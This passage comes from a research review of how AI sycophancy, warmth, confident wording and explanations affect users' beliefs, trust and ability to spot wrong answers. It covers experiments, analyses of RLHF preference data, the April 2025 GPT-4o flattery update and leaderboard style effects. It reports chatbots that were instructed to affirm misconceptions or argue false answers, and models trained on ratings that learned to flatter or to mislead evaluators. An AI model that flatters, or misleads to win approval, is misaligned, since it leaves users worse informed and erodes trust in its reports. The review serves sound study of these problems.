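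The result for opinion change is tentative, partly because the researchers observed sycophancy instead of assigning it. A stubborn user might both provoke more challenges and be harder to move. Nearly all conversations also contained sycophancy. If the three groups were about equal in size, only around 40 conversations lacked it, and about three of those were with the assistant that had no stance. The finding about alignment therefore depends on a comparison with roughly three people.

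The analysis may also have missed the most important effect, because it seems to have tested whether sycophancy moved people in one direction along the scale. If sycophancy had made the assistant more persuasive when arguing for either position, the two effects would have largely cancelled out. The margin of error was also about half a point either way, more than the whole effect of arguing "too far". A separate check found no sign that sycophancy pushed the two sides further apart, and its estimate was of a slight move towards the middle. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment is better evidence that validation has little effect on beliefs, because they assigned validation at random.

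### Feeling persuaded

Participants in the feminism experiment rated the assistant as about equally persuasive whichever position it took, even though one position moved opinions more than twice as far as the other. Sycophantic conversations seemed more persuasive to participants, but there was no detectable difference in how far they moved opinions.

As in Hahn and Oaksford's distinction, an argument for something you already believe can be thoroughly convincing without changing your mind. An assistant that seems to share your views will feel persuasive for the same reason. People also can't observe what they would have thought without the conversation, so they may misjudge how much it changed their views.

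Chatbots can also change people's views without seeming much more convincing. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 people talked both to chatbots that shifted their moral judgements and to control chatbots, and found the two kinds about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people were unaware of the influence. That goes a little too far, because a study of 53 people could miss a modest difference in ratings, but participants clearly didn't find the influential chatbots far more convincing.

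### When praise seems insincere

Flattery can also put people off. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied an assistant's stance and tone independently. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version began with a neutral overview and asked for the user's opinion. It then either took the user's side or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the user or spoke in a neutral, professional way. The table shows how authentic each version seemed, on a seven-point scale.

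| | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The assistant that praised people and agreed with them seemed the least authentic. One participant compared it to a "yes man", and others complained that it added little to their arguments. But when the assistant's tone was neutral, agreement made it seem more authentic. One person who got this version decided that it agreed because they were "making good points". In terms of the Bayesian models, praise gave users a clue that they were talking to the flatterer, which people who got the neutral version didn't have.

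Sun and Wang conclude that praise combined with agreement lowers trust, but they infer this indirectly, from the finding that people who thought the assistant less authentic trusted it less. Praise also made the assistant feel more like a social companion, which was associated with more trust. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising assistants only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones.

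Beliefs hardly moved in any group. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 72.9% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral-toned assistant that agreed with them, compared with 57.1% for the neutral-toned one that gave both sides. Sun and Wang call this reinforcement, but it includes people who didn't change at all, and with around 50 people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the gap held up, it would be worrying, because the agreement people found most sincere would also be the most effective at preserving their existing opinions.

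### Warmth

Keeping the arguments identical gives a cleaner test of warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city considering a flood barrier, so that none of their 407 British participants could already have an opinion about it. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks. An AI assistant then gave them prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The warm version opened by praising the participant's question and added emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

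Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than with the plain version. Personal analogies alone reduced persuasion by a similar amount, but the two together were about as persuasive as the plain version. Adding warmth to an answer that already had personal analogies therefore increased persuasion, by an estimated 4 points. Averaged over personal and impersonal answers, the effect of warmth was close to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth generally weakens an argument.

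Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on what people decided. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like a sales tactic and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Both explanations are untested and concern a rather crude kind of warmth. Cheng and colleagues, who also varied warmth, found that it raised moral trust without changing how right people felt they were.

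### Confident and hedged wording

Confidence is harder to separate from content than warmth is. Adding "great question" to an argument doesn't change its claims, but changing "this may be why output held" to "this is clearly why output held" makes a stronger claim, which needs better evidence. A reader who takes hedges seriously should be less persuaded by the hedged version, and would be responding to more than style.

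*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 800 people an AI's explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others had a flaw the researchers had inserted. The wording was hedged ("perhaps", "it seems"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, whether they agreed with the judgement and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

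Confident wording had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, but it cut the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. That would lower a 50% chance of reporting an error to about 38%. The estimate seems to include the sound explanations, in which 15.5% of people also reported errors. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to object to any explanation, sound or flawed, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

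Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", reduced people's trust and their agreement with its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing a model's uncertainty can also lower people's confidence in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, that confidence fell from 4.25 to 4.09 when the display gave the uncertainty of the whole answer, and to 3.96 when it gave more detail about the relations within the answer. Marking the uncertainty of individual words made no significant difference. The displays lowered confidence by about as much when the model was right as when it was wrong, so they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

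Telling people how confident a model is can make them more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 to 7 percentage points but raised their confidence by more. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7.0 points when people saw only the answer and by 14.1 when they also saw the model's confidence, which brought no significant gain in accuracy. Even answers given with 80% to 90% confidence, the lower of the two ranges tested, made people more overconfident without making them more accurate.

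Hedging probably helps only if it matches the model's real chance of being right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers reworded explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, and people became better at judging which answers were correct. Hedging every answer equally would not help people do this.

### Length and detail

The same experiments found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not improve the answer's accuracy. Length seems to act here as a peripheral cue, in Petty and Cacioppo's sense.

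It is less clear that making an argument longer helps it change beliefs. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI persuaders wrote longer and more complex messages than the human persuaders, expressed more conviction and hedged less. Any of these differences, or none, could explain why the AI was more persuasive. Its advantage shrank over successive questions while the humans' persuasiveness held steady, so participants may have been getting used to the AI's style.

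Experiments that deliberately vary length suggest that persuasion depends on content rather than length. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the replies didn't make them less effective against conspiracy theories, but removing the facts and arguments did. In the flood experiment, personal analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the flood budget, and on their own they made the answers less persuasive. Extra words that carry no evidence may weaken an argument, although they can still reassure someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer.

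### Agreeing before correcting

Many assistants say what the user got right before disagreeing. This order might make people listen to the correction, or it might lead them to notice only the agreement. None of these experiments varies the order alone, but a few come close.

In Sun and Wang's experiment, the assistant that praised people and then gave both sides seemed more authentic than the one that praised and agreed. Thirteen participants said they appreciated that the assistant acknowledged their view and then offered others. Naveed and Fain instructed one persona to lead with agreement, and it changed opinions about as often as their objective persona and got higher ratings. Frantzi and colleagues' assistants praised the user in nearly every conversation and still moved opinions towards their own side. Opening with agreement therefore seems to make disagreement more pleasant without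 stopping it from changing opinions, provided that the assistant does go on to disagree.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made false statements, which the chatbot itself, an expert or a web page then corrected. Belief in the errors fell by about the same amount in all three groups, but the chatbot kept more of its credibility when it made the correction itself. With only 102 participants, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in belief. Still, an assistant that has wrongly agreed with a user seems to lose little by admitting it.

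### One counterargument written four ways

Suppose a supporter of the four-day week asks whether a successful trial means that hospitals should adopt it. The assistant's counterargument is that every firm in the trial volunteered. It could write this in four ways:

- **Neutral and hedged:** "The trial may not apply to hospitals. Every firm volunteered, so perhaps a shorter week suited them unusually well."
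- **Neutral and confident:** "The trial clearly doesn't apply to hospitals. Every firm volunteered, so a shorter week obviously suited them unusually well."
- **Warm and hedged:** the hedged text, after "What a thoughtful question! I can see why this trial is encouraging."
- **Warm and confident:** the confident text, after the same opening.

The table gives a rough prediction for each.

| Version | Liking | Belief |
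|---|---|---|
| Neutral and hedged | Acceptable, perhaps with slightly less trust | Moves a little less than with the confident version, if there is a difference |
| Neutral and confident | Much the same | Moves about as far or slightly further, and fewer readers question the reasoning |
| Warm and hedged | Probably the highest | Moves about as far as with the neutral version, or less if the warmth seems out of place |
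| Warm and confident | High, unless the praise looks like a tactic | Hard to predict, but again fewer readers question the reasoning |

These predictions are uncertain because no experiment here crossed warmth with hedging, and the flood experiment shows that two features can have a different effect together than their separate effects suggest. The confident versions are also worse arguments. The firms volunteered, which is a reason to suspect that the shorter week suited them, but it doesn't make this obvious, so a reader who accepts the word "obviously" has become too sure.

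Removing the point about volunteers would probably affect users' beliefs much more than switching between these four versions. An assistant that wrote "What a thoughtful question! I can see why this trial is encouraging, but I don't think it applies to hospitals" might be just as pleasant to talk to, but most users probably wouldn't change their minds because it would give them no reason to.

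## Tasks with a right answer: can users tell good AI reasoning from bad?

Physics problems have known answers, unlike most questions about the four-day week, so researchers can use them to test whether people approve of an AI's reasoning more often when it is correct.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

People can misjudge an AI's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Discernment means avoiding both mistakes.

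Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. An AI had answered four of the eight correctly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether its answer was right. One group also read an explanation of why the AI's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The table shows how that group would judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

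| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 74 | 26 (under-reliance) |
| 100 wrong answers | 58 (over-reliance) | 42 |

This group accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but they judged only 58% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The other groups saw either the text the model wrote while working on the problem, a summary of that text, arguments both for and against the answer, or no explanation.

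| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Why the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and the full working widened it as much as the arguments for and against did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and that the other explanations just made people more accepting. People who saw the two-sided arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, seven points fewer than people who saw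 no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that difference could easily be chance.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to correctness. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. When they found the model's full working helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, compared with 36% when they didn't. They also judged its answers correctly less often when they found the working helpful (56% compared with 67%). Some people may have first decided that the answer was right, and called the working helpful for that reason.

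How much each mistake matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people responded to it as they did to this one when it explained why it was correct, they would accept 29 wrong answers and reject 247 right ones out of 1,000. Under-reliance would then be by far the more common mistake, although people would presumably learn to accept more answers from such an accurate AI.

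### Explanations for false claims

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe a false claim more when it comes with reasons. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements seemed, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's verdict on each one, which was wrong half the time, and could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

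Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations therefore made wrong verdicts more convincing, but the verdicts alone caused most of the change in belief.

The misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that people already leaned towards the truth on many headlines, so honest explanations had less to change.

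The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be true too. "Output rose in the trial, because the firms were pleased with it" is invalid, since firms can be pleased for other reasons. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. The researchers aimed for about equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations, so a rough calculation suggests that valid ones added about half a point to belief in false headlines and invalid ones about 0.15. So people seem to have noticed many of the bad inferences. But when the AI called a true headline false, validity made no significant difference.

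The answer key in this kind of research can be wrong. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders really are bright orange. The results above come from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

When Park and colleagues planted different kinds of flaw in an AI's moral reasoning, people found missing information the hardest to detect. Those who reported a flaw agreed with the AI much less and trusted it much less than those who missed it, whose trust stayed close to the level for sound reasoning. So people seem to care about errors when they notice them. Disagreement may also explain part of this link, because someone who dislikes the AI's verdict, like the second of Kelly's two readers, has more reason to search for a flaw.

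Developers may also be unintentionally making errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

### How accurate people think the AI is

A user who can't check an answer can still try to estimate how likely the AI is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to do this from the AI's explanation alone. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models, answered multiple-choice exam questions and trivia questions.

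The researchers compared people's estimates with the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer. They measured calibration, which is whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also measured discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

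The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), while people reading their explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers got very little of it from the explanations.

People also overestimated how accurate the models were, but the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard, and their expectations might have been more accurate in ordinary use. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

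Explanations that expressed doubt when the model was unsure improved people's estimates of whether the AI was right, but didn't improve their own answers to the exam questions. People chose the AI's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice from an AI made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

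### Learning from an assistant's record

These experiments give people little experience with the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of their answers with an assistant that was told to argue for a particular option and allowed to say false things. The assistant was right in all of the first four discussions for some participants and wrong in all four for others. It always disagreed with the participant in the fifth.

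The table shows how many people switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question. "Feedback" means they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first two rows.

| Fifth question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Person was unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Person was unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
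| Person was confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Person was confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, but the assistant's record made no significant difference for people who got none. The 61% is less worrying than it looks, because those participants had so little confidence in their first answers that the researchers estimate about 40% would have switched by chance. The last two rows are more troubling, because those participants started out right, with average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

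People's trust in the assistant generally started high and fell when they saw it make mistakes. Even with feedback, they couldn't tell why it had been wrong. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them.

People showed some discernment on questions they felt sure about. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions where they were least sure, it was no more persuasive when it was right. This suggests that people need some knowledge of their own to recognise a bad argument, and that a fluent explanation doesn't make up for lacking it.

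However, the models' behavior may explain part of this result. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it was defending a false answer. Before their last experiment, the researchers dropped the six questions on which this happened most. In that experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 63% of the time when it argued for a false one. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

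### A chatbot that agrees with the wrong diagnosis

An assistant can also mislead people by going along with a mistake they have already made. Jessica Bo and colleagues studied this in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs each to repair, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program had four planted faults. In the wine program, for example, some measurements were on a vastly larger scale than others, and the repair was to put them all on the same scale.

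Each student used a different chatbot for each program, and the researchers balanced the order and pairing across students. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the planted faults read each question and gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions. One chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The other had no instructions about agreeing, and tended to correct the misconceptions once it had the list.

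The students wrote down their theories about what was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot. The researchers scored the repaired programs from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (as good as a version with every fault fixed). Students averaged 49 with the correcting chatbot and 5 with the agreeing one, and a score of 5 was not significantly better than leaving the program alone.

The students asked each chatbot about the same number of misconceived questions and followed its advice about equally often. But the agreeing chatbot gave unhelpful advice more often, so students followed unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with it and 3% with the other. One student asked the agreeing chatbot about an irrelevant problem, got code for it, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

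Before and after each session, the students also rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The correcting chatbot shifted their confidence towards the right answers, especially where they had started wrong, and the agreeing one didn't. But the number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the correcting chatbot seems mainly to have changed how sure they were.

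Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to agreement. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting, and twelve noticed no difference. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they rated the correcting one higher for offering alternative ideas and thought its program had improved more.

The students had some sense that one session had gone better, but many credited how well they had asked their questions. This complicates the lesson from the reasoning questions, where feedback protected people. These students could run their programs and see the scores, but they couldn't tell from a bad score whether the fault lay with the chatbot, their question or their own fix.

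The harm was far greater here than in the email-writing experiment, probably because this agreeing chatbot was instructed to withhold the correction the student needed. The experiment tests the effect of false agreement and provides little evidence about praise. It probably also exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. The list of misconceptions made one chatbot unusually good at correcting people, and the instructions made the other unusually bad at it. The researchers also told students to lead with their own theories, which gave the agreeing chatbot more to agree with than an open question about what was wrong with the code would have.

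### Novices and experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices tended to rely too much on advice and experts too little. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed the advice were more likely to get the diagnosis wrong. Wrong advice misled less experienced radiologists more easily.

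People can under-rely on a chatbot even without much expertise. One of Bo and colleagues' students insisted that the income program couldn't be overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The correcting chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the explanation and left the fault in place. The student later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with this belief, even though the belief was only minutes old and had nothing to do with politics.

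Knowing the answer to a particular question seems to help much more than feeling expert in its subject. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem at once judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, but only 61.5% of the time when they read arguments for and against. Those who thought they might solve the problem given time did better with the two-sided arguments (64% correct) than without an explanation (47.4%). The groups were small, but it is plausible that arguments on both sides help people who are unsure and make people who already know the answer doubt it.

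In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the AI's answers on it. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who claimed more knowledge believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation, and scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. Jones and colleagues did find that people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting the assistant, but resistance is only useful when the assistant is wrong.

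Practice with chatbots may help. In the programming experiment, the agreeing chatbot did much less damage to the beliefs of students who used AI heavily. But only nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily, and heavy users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy.

### From puzzles to moral and political arguments

The finding about feedback is probably the one that best carries over to political and interpersonal disputes. Jones and colleagues point out that these disputes may never get a decisive answer, so someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel may never learn that it was bad. If people can't learn to distrust an assistant that is wrong about physics until they see the answers, they are unlikely to learn to distrust one that gives bad advice about a family quarrel.

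When people were unsure of their answer to a reasoning question, the assistant moved their confidence by about 33 points out of 100, roughly three times the usual shift in the political experiments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) notes that people generally take less advice when they are confident and more when a task is hard. This may help explain the difference, since most people have firmer views on the death penalty than on a probability puzzle.

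People who felt sure about a reasoning question were better at resisting false arguments, presumably because some of them knew relevant facts. But firm political views may not help in the same way, since someone can feel just as sure about immigration out of loyalty to a party. Puzzles also leave out most of the belief-consistency effect, because hardly anyone minds which answer is right. People may therefore be worse at judging political arguments than puzzles.

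Park and colleagues' experiment comes closest to bridging the two, because it planted known flaws in moral reasoning. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the AI's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. In the conspiracy experiments, which also had a factual answer on a subject people cared about, Costello and colleagues found that people were about as easy to mislead as to inform.

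The puzzle experiments are most relevant to the factual steps in an argument about the four-day week. They suggest that many users would not notice if the argument cited an invented trial, some would notice if a conclusion didn't follow from the trial's results, and few would notice if the argument left out hospitals. The experiments are much less relevant to whether a free Friday is worth a longer wait for an operation, because two people who spotted every error in the argument could still disagree about that.

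## Ratings, preference data and surveys from systems in use

Outside experiments, people often rate AI answers with a single click, and usually nobody checks whether the answer was right. Developers use these ratings to train models and to decide which models to release. The ratings are hard to interpret because nobody has randomly assigned users to good or bad arguments.

### From a click to a training signal

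One main way developers collect ratings is pairwise comparison, in which people choose between two responses. This method is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers made the choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, while visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena type their own questions and vote between two models' answers.

The other way to collect ratings is with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an argument for the four-day week may never have seen a better one, or any argument against it.

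A common way to turn pairwise votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* uses to rank chatbots. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Reward models often use the same formula. If raters choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, the agreeing answer's score will be higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24. The gap is small, but an assistant trained only to produce the higher-scoring answer would agree whenever the answers were otherwise equal. Real training is less extreme, because answers differ in many ways and developers combine several signals.

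### What predicted a preferred answer in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or better supported. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices, with the others held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

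No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also had an advantage, so these results don't show that raters preferred agreement to truth.

The measure of agreement was also very broad. It would count a meat-free recipe given to a vegetarian, which matches the person's preferences but isn't flattery. An answer was classed as "truthful" if GPT-4 labelled it truthful.

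Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people prefer a true answer to one that agrees with the user, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions. The workers didn't hold these misconceptions, so they had less reason than a real user to want agreement.

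For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time across all difficulty levels. The agreeing answers had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that a ketogenic diet is safe and effective for weight loss.

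Training on such scores had mixed effects. When the researchers used the reward model to select the best of several answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, so reinforcement learning on ratings can't be the only cause.

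### Was the agreement deserved?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the question again in 2026, with a grader that also judged whether each user's claim was valid. Their data came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
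|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The two answers were often equally agreeable, so agreement couldn't have determined which one raters chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the idea that raters simply teach models to flatter.

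The votes from Chatbot Arena are a partial exception, with a gap of 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morals and relationships. The larger gap fits the experiments in which people rated agreeing replies higher, but it is uncertain. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category with so few would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The same gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment it slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

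Training can also encourage agreement without any human raters, because developers sometimes use AI models to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained to promote 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to promote the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

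They also tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

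The best-documented case of user ratings affecting a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including newer training data, changes to memory, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report a test of the thumbs ratings alone, so the common explanation that thumbs-up clicks caused the problem is plausible but unproven.

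Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of these users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

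The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please people without helping them would probably pass.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that once everyone had the update, users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The episode is evidence that people both reward flattery and object to it.

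These reactions are compatible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, and users may well enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition. The complaints may also have come from a minority who strongly disliked the flattery, while most people mildly enjoyed it or didn't notice. A third possibility is that users learned from each other. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see the same assistant praise a stranger's terrible plan, which in terms of the Bayesian models shows that its praise is nearly worthless as evidence.

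OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good.

### Style on public leaderboards

Leaderboards give a better view of what wins votes, because they compare many models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the site's votes for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The adjustment changed the ranking; on hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third (LMSYS, 2024).

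When *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (now Arena) added emojis and tone to the analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

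These results don't prove that style swayed voters. An answer about the four-day week may be longer because it discusses hospitals, and a cheerful answer may come from a model that is better in other ways. Adjusting for length removes some of the credit for useful content along with any credit for padding, so the adjusted ranking doesn't measure argument quality either.

Scale AI collects comparisons for its leaderboard during people's chats and suggests that they switch to the model they preferred, so voters have some reason to choose an assistant they would like to keep using. Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, presumably because people favour faster answers.

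### Arguments that nobody asked for

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often chatbots try to persuade users who haven't asked them to. They took 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things, and turned each into an opening question. Language models played both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations. The assistant was told to be persuasive in some conversations and had only minimal instructions in the others.

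Another model searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. The replies were written without any instruction to persuade, but 7,654 of 7,657 contained at least one technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 68.9% of replies. The next was framing (presenting the facts in a way that favours one interpretation), in 34.3%. Only 63.4% of the top Reddit comments on the same posts contained any technique, and 22.6% appealed to logic. The Reddit commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, and only they used threats.

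The figure of nearly 100% is less sinister than it sounds, because the definition of persuasion is broad enough to include giving a reason or encouraging someone who is depressed. An assistant could avoid persuasion in this sense only by giving bare answers, which would often be less useful. Chatbot replies also tend to be longer than Reddit comments, so a persuasion technique has more chances to appear in them.

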